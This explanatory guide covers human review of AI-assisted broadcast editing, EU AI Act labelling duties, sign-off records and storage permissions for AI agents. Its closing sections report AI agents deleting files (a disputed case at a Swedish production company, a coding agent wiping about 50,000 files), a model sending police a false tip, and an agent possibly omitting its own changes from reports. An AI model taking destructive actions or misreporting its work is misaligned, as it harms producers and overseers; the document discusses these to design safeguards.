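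Research on double checking is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which using two searchers reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen, so there is no strong reason to replace a second reviewer with planted errors where the risk is severe.

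A second reviewer is more useful if they work differently from the first and don't see the first reviewer's notes. They can use headphones instead of speakers, or start halfway through so that they are fresh for the part the first reviewer checked while tired. One can concentrate on sound and the other on picture, as long as somebody checks all of both. Several people listening to the same feed in one truck, as at the BAFTAs, are much less useful than several reviewers working independently.

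When the risk is exposing an anonymous witness or broadcasting a racial slur before the watershed, at least one of the two reviewers needs to check the whole programme without seeing the AI's flags.

### Live and near-live programmes

Nobody can review a live programme in full before it goes out. A transmission delay gives the team some time by broadcasting the programme a little later, and the length of the delay determines what the team can do.

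| Delay | What the team can do |
|---|---|
| None | Cut away from the speaker, apologise and stop any repeat |
| A few seconds | Mute the sound or switch to a safe picture before viewers hear the word |
| Several minutes | Replay a doubtful moment and ask a colleague |
| An hour or more | Check the whole recording while there is still time to edit it |

A short delay works only if the person listening can act alone. If they need one second to recognise a word, two to decide and one to press the button, a ten-second delay leaves six seconds to spare. But if they have to ring an executive for permission, the word will have gone out before anybody answers. A named person on each shift therefore needs the authority to cut, and a promise that they won't be punished for a cut that proves unnecessary.

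In June 2025 the BBC streamed the punk-rap duo Bob Vylan live from the Glastonbury festival, and staff didn't pull the stream after the frontman led the crowd in an anti-Israel chant. The Straits Times reports that the BBC later stopped broadcasting "high risk" musical performances live. A festival crowd's chant is easy to hear, so staff probably had trouble deciding and acting rather than detecting the problem. The safest choice for such an event may be to record it and show it later.

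Before the event, the team should agree on a list of words and a response to each. For a racial slur, the plan might be to mute the sound at once, switch to a wide shot and have the presenter read a prepared apology. For milder swearing after the watershed, it might be to do nothing. The BBC had a plan of this kind for the BAFTAs, and the team followed it when they heard the word, but the plan couldn't help when nobody heard it.

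One person should therefore do nothing but listen on headphones. A colleague elsewhere should monitor the programme as viewers receive it, since they may clearly hear a word that is inaudible in a noisy truck. According to Screen Daily (2026), the BBC is reviewing its production setup at live events to make sure it effectively monitors what goes to air in real time. Davidson also questioned why he had been sitting near a microphone. A production that expects an outburst can move the microphone, or at least have somebody listen to it separately.

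Speech detection software can usefully supplement a human listener. It isn't affected by boredom, and with a two-hour delay it can check the separate recording from every microphone. But the slur at the BAFTAs was so indistinct that software might well have missed it too, so a human still needs to listen even when the transcript has no flags.

If somebody reports a word, the team should find the exact moment before closing the report. At the BAFTAs, that would have meant asking who was on stage and checking the answer against the list of cuts. The answer might have been vague, because people in the hall had heard two outbursts within ten minutes. In that case, someone should have replayed the footage around both, and the two-hour delay left plenty of time to do so.

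### Setting a deadline for withdrawal

The team also needs to decide beforehand when to take a programme offline. Withdrawing it is worthwhile when

q × H > R

where q is the chance that the report is right, H is the harm of leaving the programme up while somebody checks, and R is the cost of removing it for that time. Suppose that an hour with an audible slur online would do £30,000 of harm, and an hour without the programme would cost £600 in complaints and lost viewing. These figures are invented, but with them the company should remove the programme if there is more than a 2 per cent chance that the report is right. A team that was 90 per cent sure nobody could hear the word should still take it down.

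The complaints unit's reasoning about the BAFTAs supports the same conclusion. The team left the programme up because they didn't think the word was audible. Since they couldn't be sure, they should have taken it down.

A workable rule has two deadlines, because the BBC seems to have lost time both deciding and carrying out the decision. For example, the duty editor might have 15 minutes from the first credible report to decide, and the streaming team another 15 to remove the programme. If the editor hasn't decided in time, the programme comes down automatically. Someone with the technical access to remove it has to be on duty all night, and the company should practise with a harmless programme to check whether 15 minutes is realistic.

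The same order should cover scheduled repeats, clips on social media and copies sent to other channels. Before the programme goes back online, someone who didn't make the correction should watch the replacement, starting with the reported moment, and then check the subtitles for the same word.

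## Who signs, what is recorded, and what the software may not do

A review protects viewers only if the reviewer can reach someone who can stop the programme, and if the channel transmits the file the reviewer watched. ITV2 and TVNZ both did not meet the second condition. ITV2's subtitles came from a different version, and TVNZ's re-cut item had lost its blur. Both mistakes can happen without AI, but software that can edit, rename and export files by itself creates more chances to repeat them.

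### Who answers for the use of AI

At the BBC, producers raise any proposed use of generative AI at commissioning. Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance* describes a new box for this on the forms that set out what a commissioned programme will be. Producers discuss the proposed use with the commissioner, who then consults the BBC's internal teams. Jupp, one of the BBC's AI leads, said the BBC didn't want this to become "hugely bureaucratic" for independent producers, who already discuss other editorial issues at the same stage.

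Asking this early puts the question to someone who can still refuse. But the form records a plan that may change. An editor who tries a new voice tool in the last week of post-production may never think of a form that somebody else completed eight months earlier. The producer should update the entry at delivery with a list of what AI actually changed, and the commissioner should compare that list with the original plan.

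The BBC keeps the human check even as tools improve. Its executive Rhodri Talfan Davies told IBC that AI usually speeds up the work, but the risk of error still makes human oversight necessary. The BBC also plans to label its use of AI wherever audiences might feel misled without a label, for example in live text commentaries.

Channel 4 considers what judgement is involved and wants people with suitable expertise to make it, while Netflix decides whether to permit a particular use of AI. Both approaches are sensible, but a company could follow either and still be unable to name the person who approved a file it transmitted.

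A post house can't approve the content alone. Its effects supervisor can confirm that a blur covers a person's face in every frame, but may not know what the production promised that person. The post house therefore signs to confirm that it made and checked the listed changes, and the broadcaster's approver signs for the content.

One person should sign for the broadcaster. If several people sign, each may assume that another watched the programme. The approver needs access to the original footage and enough authority to delay delivery, and should not be the person who made the edit. The company also needs to name a deputy, so that nobody borrows the approver's password when the approver is unavailable.

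### Whom European law holds responsible

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets transparency duties for two kinds of company. A "provider", such as the maker of an editing tool, must ensure that generated or manipulated output carries a mark that other software can read. A "deployer", a company that uses the tool professionally, must tell the audience about certain kinds of content.

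When an editor or freelancer works under a company's instructions, the company is the deployer, not the individual, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines, which the Commission approved on 20 July 2026, are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. However, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference.

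A broadcaster that only transmits what somebody else made is not a deployer, and neither is a company that commissions an advertisement without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI. So when a channel buys a finished drama, the labelling duty would normally stay with the producer, though a British channel would still answer to Ofcom for the programme itself.

A channel may become a deployer as it takes more control. A deployer decides what the AI is for and how to use it, but doesn't have to operate the software. A commissioner who orders a witness's face replaced and chooses the method may therefore make the channel a deployer. The contract should state which company adds the label, and the channel should check that the label is still in the file it transmits.

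A company outside the EU, such as a British or American one, has the same duty if it directs or authorises distribution there, but not if the programme reaches European viewers by a route it could neither foresee nor control. A deployer or provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

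### When human review removes the need for a label

Article 50(4) treats text differently from pictures and sound.

A company must label AI text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. For a broadcaster, this would include an AI summary of a council decision on its news website. The label is not required if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

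Human review doesn't remove the duty to label a deep fake. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated pictures, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. If software generates a realistic clip of a minister giving a speech, the broadcaster has to label it even if editors have checked every frame.

The European Commission reads the definition broadly. An invented person counts as "existing" if they could plausibly exist, and an effect can meet the definition even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone. The company must also consider the whole audience it can reasonably foresee. If children are likely to watch, an effect that would fool only children may meet the definition.

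Films and dramas get more lenient treatment, partly because many of their effects aren't deep fakes. Cinema audiences don't expect backgrounds and explosions to be authentic, so the generated building collapse in *The Eternaut* would probably need no label. But the guidelines treat digital replicas, de-ageing and simulated performances, "including parts thereof", as likely deep fakes.

If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the company must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing. The June 2026 *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues explains how in Commitment 3 for deployers. The label must include the letters "AI" and stay noticeable for long enough. It can appear in the credits, in the description next to the video or, for a cinema, on the ticket.

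The Code also requires this disclosure no later than when a viewer first sees the material, yet it lists end credits as one possible place for it. End credits seem too late for this, since the viewer may have seen the face an hour earlier. It is safer to put the disclosure at the start of the programme or in the streaming service's description.

Factual programmes usually need the ordinary label. For video, the Code requires it at the beginning, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after every commercial break. A programme that both informs and entertains counts as informative, so a documentary maker can't avoid the ordinary label by calling a realistic reconstruction art. A replacement face that hides a witness in a documentary would probably need this label too, because viewers could mistake it for the witness's real face.

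Under these rules, the new groom in *Together* appears to be a deep fake in a work of fiction. The altered mouths in *Fall* are a less clear case, but it seems fair to call them a simulated part of a performance. Neither needs a label, because the duty doesn't apply to deep fakes made before 2 August 2026. The rule for text is different. An article that a company generated in July and published in September needed a label unless the exception for human review applied. A company should therefore record the date of each change the software makes.

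### Where ordinary editing ends

The guidelines distinguish ordinary editing from substantive changes. Ordinary editing prepares existing material for release without generating anything new. A change that materially affects the material's meaning, style or intent is no longer ordinary editing. The distinction applies to the tool maker's duty to mark output, but a post house can use it to predict which of its files should carry a mark.

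| Change | Treatment in the guidelines | Why a person may still need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction, small colour corrections, rescaling | Ordinary editing | Heavy noise reduction can swallow a quiet word |
| Pixelating or blurring a face | Ordinary editing | One missed frame can identify a witness |
| Filling in picture to fit another screen shape | Ordinary editing if the effect is cosmetic | The new picture can show clothing the person never wore |
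| Removing a person or object | Ordinary unless it changes the meaning | Evidence may disappear with the object |
| Replacing a face | Change of substance | The new expression may alter the testimony |
| Generating realistic speech in a particular person's voice | Change of substance | The person may never have said it |

The second row matters most when planning a workflow. The law treats blurring a witness's face as a routine edit, like levelling the horizon, but no other task in television has a stronger case for checking every frame. When a lawyer says a change needs no label, the producer still doesn't know how much checking it needs.

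For the company using the tool, the test is whether the result is a deep fake. The guidelines list removing a passer-by from a background as a change that may be too minor to matter, but add that substantial AI editing of the background in a journalistic picture may well matter. In journalistic work, there is therefore good reason to check what the passer-by was doing there before removing them.

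Joining two genuine clips is harder to classify. A tool that only selects or arranges existing material falls outside the marking duty, but the guidelines' list of changes that require a mark includes composite video clips that alter how people or events appear. If an AI editor made a join like the one in *Panorama*, a lawyer could argue that it needs a mark or that it doesn't. The broadcaster should correct the join, since viewers wouldn't learn from an "AI" label that 55 minutes of the speech were missing.

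Tools on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Faegre Drinker. Viewers can't see these marks, so a broadcaster can't count them as its own label.

### What counts as a genuine review

The guidelines also set a standard for the human review that lets text go without the label. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and professional judgement, examine the substance deliberately, and at least check the facts. An editor who relies on editorial control instead must have real authority to approve, change or reject the text.

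A spelling check doesn't meet this standard, nor does quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content. A written policy isn't enough by itself. The guidelines also don't allow a second AI system to review and edit an article if a human then only glances at the grammar.

This standard does not legally apply to video, but it is worth adopting there. An executive who has confirmed only an episode's running time and loudness has done the equivalent of a spelling check. To review the substance, someone has to judge whether the edit is fair, the disguise works, and the rules for that time slot allow what remains.

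Any substantive AI change after the sign-off cancels the exception for text. If an editor approves an article at 4pm and a tool rewrites its opening at 5pm, the company has to label the article or have somebody review it again.

Under the Code's Commitment 4, media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describes the staff and procedures behind the reviews. They don't have to document each review. Companies that use deep fakes also need to describe how they label them, and the Code suggests including real examples.

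Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign has to prove its compliance some other way, and the European Commission expects it to compare its own measures with the Code's. Regulators will probably ask it more questions.

The European Media Freedom Act defines "editorial responsibility" as effective control over the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications for a media service, whether or not national law makes the media company liable for them. Under the guidelines, the AI Act's term should be read in line with this definition, though it also applies to publishers that aren't media companies. A freelance reviewer doesn't take on editorial responsibility by checking an episode, because the channel still decides whether and when to show it.

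European law therefore doesn't require a separate approval record for every episode, but a record is useful if a complaint arrives later. Six weeks after the broadcast, the freelancer who checked the programme may be working elsewhere, and nobody may remember whether version 3 or version 4 went out.

### A sign-off record for one episode

The record has to identify the file by something more reliable than its name, such as a checksum, because two different files can both have "final" in their names. A checksum is a short code that software calculates from the file's entire contents. SHA-256, a common type, produces a 64-character code that changes completely if one pixel in the file changes.

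This record is for an invented late-night drama that a channel wants to show in the early evening. Its checksums show only their first and last four characters.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Programme and version | Series 2, episode 4; early-evening version 3, for the UK and Ireland; 58 minutes |
| Picture and sound file | S2E4_evening_v3; checksum 7c1e…b940 |
| Subtitle file | S2E4_evening_v3_English; checksum 03da…6f27 |
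| Source | Late-night master, version 7; checksum e58b…21cc |
| AI tool 1 | Speech detector 4.2 flagged 41 moments. The editor muted 22 and rejected 19. |
| AI tool 2 | Masking tool 2.0 tracked a blur over an obscene gesture, 12:14 to 12:17. |
| AI tool 3 | Lip-replacement tool 1.6 fitted the actor's new recording of one line, 44:12 to 44:15. Generated on 29 October 2026. |
| Changes without AI | The editor muted one mumbled word at 31:07. |
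| First review | Helen Marsh, compliance editor, watched the late-night master with the flags hidden, 2 November, 09:05 to 10:50. She logged 21 words, 20 of which the detector had also flagged. |
| Second review | Helen Marsh watched the exported evening version in full with subtitles on, 3 November, 09:10 to 10:40. She stepped through the blur frame by frame and compared the replaced line with the original. |
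| Not reviewed | Audio description. This approval doesn't cover it. |
| Consent and label | The actor consented in writing on 20 October. The director replied on 21 October with no objection. The Irish version carries an "AI modified" label at the start and in the programme description. |
| Open doubts | A distant shout at 52:30 might contain a swear word. Two people listened on headphones and on a television and heard none. |
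| Approver | David Osei, head of compliance. He watched all three AI changes in context, the muted word at 31:07 and the open doubt. |
| Decision and time | Approved, 3 November 2026, 14:40 |

A manager who has never seen the episode can tell from this that the first review took an hour and three-quarters, which is believable for a 58-minute programme. The manager can also use the two lists of swear words to make the rough estimate described earlier, which is 22 × 21 ÷ 20, or about 23 words in total. The editor muted 23, so probably few or none remain, unless Marsh and the detector both missed the same ones.

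People will be most tempted to leave the "Not reviewed" and "Open doubts" fields blank. An approver who keeps receiving records with no doubts should ask why, since most reviewers of an hour of drama will be unsure about something. It helps if the approver thanks reviewers for recording doubts instead of sending the record back for completion.

Software can fill in the file names, checksums, tool versions and times more reliably than a tired person. An agent could also draft the list of AI changes, but a person then needs to compare it with the timeline, because an agent listing its own changes may leave out one it made by mistake.

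### Why any change cancels the approval

If anyone alters the file after 14:40, the approval no longer applies. The easiest way to enforce this is at delivery, where the software calculates the outgoing file's checksum, looks for a current approval with the same checksum, and refuses to send the file if it finds none. This works even when everyone involved thinks the change was trivial.

Suppose the post house corrects a misspelled name in the end credits after approval. The corrected file has a new checksum and needs a new approval, but nobody has to watch the full hour again. Software can compare the two versions frame by frame. If only four seconds differ, the reviewer watches those four seconds and the moments around them, and the approver signs the new version. This might take ten minutes.

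Sometimes the comparison shows small differences everywhere, perhaps because the post house used a different compression setting. In that case the comparison can't show whether anything else changed. The post house should export the correction again with the original settings, or the reviewer should watch the whole file.

Copies for streaming services cause a similar problem, because converting a file to another format always changes its checksum. Each copy needs its own line in the record, with the checksum of the approved master it came from. Someone should then check the start, the end, the subtitles and every listed alteration in the copy. At TVNZ, anyone who checked the re-cut item for the listed blur would have seen that it was missing.

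A matching checksum proves that the channel transmitted the approved file, but it doesn't prove that the approver looked at the file before signing.

### The lost season of "The Challenge Sverige"

None of this helps if the file no longer exists. In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 was preparing to premiere the second season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* on 22 November. The edited season then disappeared from the systems of its production company, Mastiff. The editors have to cut it again, so TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

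In one of two accounts of the cause, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had "let an AI agent into the server" and that the agent deleted the finished season beyond recovery, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. Several hundred days of work were lost, and several hundred people would have to help replace it.

The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how TV4's account changed. A spokesman first blamed a technical fault. The channel said it knew nothing about an AI agent, and Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later said that no independently acting AI agent was involved, that most production companies now use AI, and that the main problem was the failure of Mastiff's backup. Finally, TV4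 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, not AI.

Priestley (2026) accepts TV4's conclusion in her headline, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. That goes a little further than the evidence. TV4 was better placed than an outsider to find out what happened, but it also had a supplier and a programme to protect, and none of the reports cites server logs or any other technical record. Aftonbladet's sources were anonymous and may have guessed. Lindqvist's first statement was also consistent with a person giving an AI tool too much access and the tool then deleting the files, but TV4's final statement rules that out.

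A company can learn from the case without knowing which account is right. In both, somebody or something had permission to delete a finished season, and the backup didn't restore it. The original footage survived, so Mastiff can still make the programme.

### Limits that hold whoever made the mistake

An agent told not to delete anything may misread the instruction or lose track of it during a long task. But if the agent's account lacks permission to delete, the storage system rejects any delete command, whatever the agent was trying to do. The same restriction keeps a tired human assistant from deleting the wrong folder.

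Watching the agent closely is no substitute. TechRadar mentions a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted nearly 50,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. That is more than 450 files a second, so the developer would have lost hundreds before reaching the keyboard.

An agent needs its own account, with fewer permissions than any person's. If it works under the editor's login, it can do whatever the editor can do, and the log won't show which of them took an action. An agent that operates an editing program through the screen and mouse has this problem by default, because it uses whichever account is open.

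| Account | Camera originals | Work in progress | Approved master | Backups | Sign-off record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Read | Read, save new versions | None | None | Draft the list of AI changes |
| Editor | Read | Read, save new versions, request deletion | Read | None | Add notes |
| Approver | Read | Read | Read | None | Approve |
| Delivery system | None | None | Read, and send if the checksum matches | None | Read |
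| Storage administrator | Read | Delete after a waiting period | Delete with a second person's agreement | Restore; delete with a second person's agreement | Read |

Camera originals should be read-only for everyone in daily use. People change the edit all day, so it can't be read-only, but the storage system should keep every saved version. The timelines contain no footage, so these versions take up little space. None of the reports specifies which files Mastiff lost, but with the footage intact, even a week-old copy of the timelines would probably have saved most of the work.

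The agent in the table can only add new versions. Blocking deletion alone isn't enough, because an agent that can overwrite files could destroy a finished episode by saving an empty timeline under its name. Moving or renaming files can do the same damage if nobody can find them before delivery.

Video fills storage quickly, so somebody still has to clear out old material. The agent can propose a list of files, and the administrator can move them to a holding area and delete them after 30 days. The company pays for the extra month of storage so that it has time to notice a mistake.

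Publishing should be restricted in the same way. An agent that prepares files for delivery should put them in a folder for review and have no password for the delivery system, the streaming service or the channel's social media accounts. It should have general internet access only if the task requires it. The Insider mentions a report in which Anthropic described its Claude model sending the police a false tip about a murder. An agent with an open internet connection and a cast list could easily leak a plot or a contributor's name.

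### Backups that somebody has tested

A backup has to keep older versions. A continuously updated copy doesn't count as one, because if somebody deletes an episode from the main server, the software deletes it from the copy a few seconds later. At least one set of older versions should be on a system that neither editors nor agents can reach from their normal accounts.

Backup software can also report success every night while saving the wrong folder, so the only dependable test is to restore something. Once a month, an assistant should choose an episode at random, restore it to an empty machine with no connection to the main server, open the timeline and play it. If clips show as missing, the backup contained the edit but not its media. It is also a bad sign if the backup stays exactly the same size during a week of busy editing.

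Regular restore tests are well worth the cost. If losing a season costs 300 working days at £320 a day, the loss is £96,000. A two-hour monthly restore test at £40 an hour costs £960 a year, so it pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an unrecoverable loss by one percentage point, even without counting the cost of a postponed premiere.

### Keeping the approval out of the agent's reach

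An agent with no permission to delete or publish could still cause a release by clicking "approve" in a browser where the approver is logged in. Approval should therefore come from a separate account on a device the agent doesn't use, with a confirmation on the approver's phone. The approval screen should show the file's name, its version and any unresolved doubts about it, so the approver can see what they are confirming.

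The company should reserve this step for actions that are hard to undo, such as release, permanent deletion or changes to permissions. If the agent asks for approval 60 times a day to rename clips, the approver will soon press "yes" without reading, and will probably do the same when it asks to send the master to the channel.

Before an agent can access a real programme, an engineer should log in with the agent's account, create a dummy episode, and try to delete it, overwrite it, rename its folder, remove its backup, send it to the channel and approve it. Every attempt should fail and appear in the log. The engineer should repeat the test after every software update, because an update or a new plug-in can restore a permission that somebody removed.
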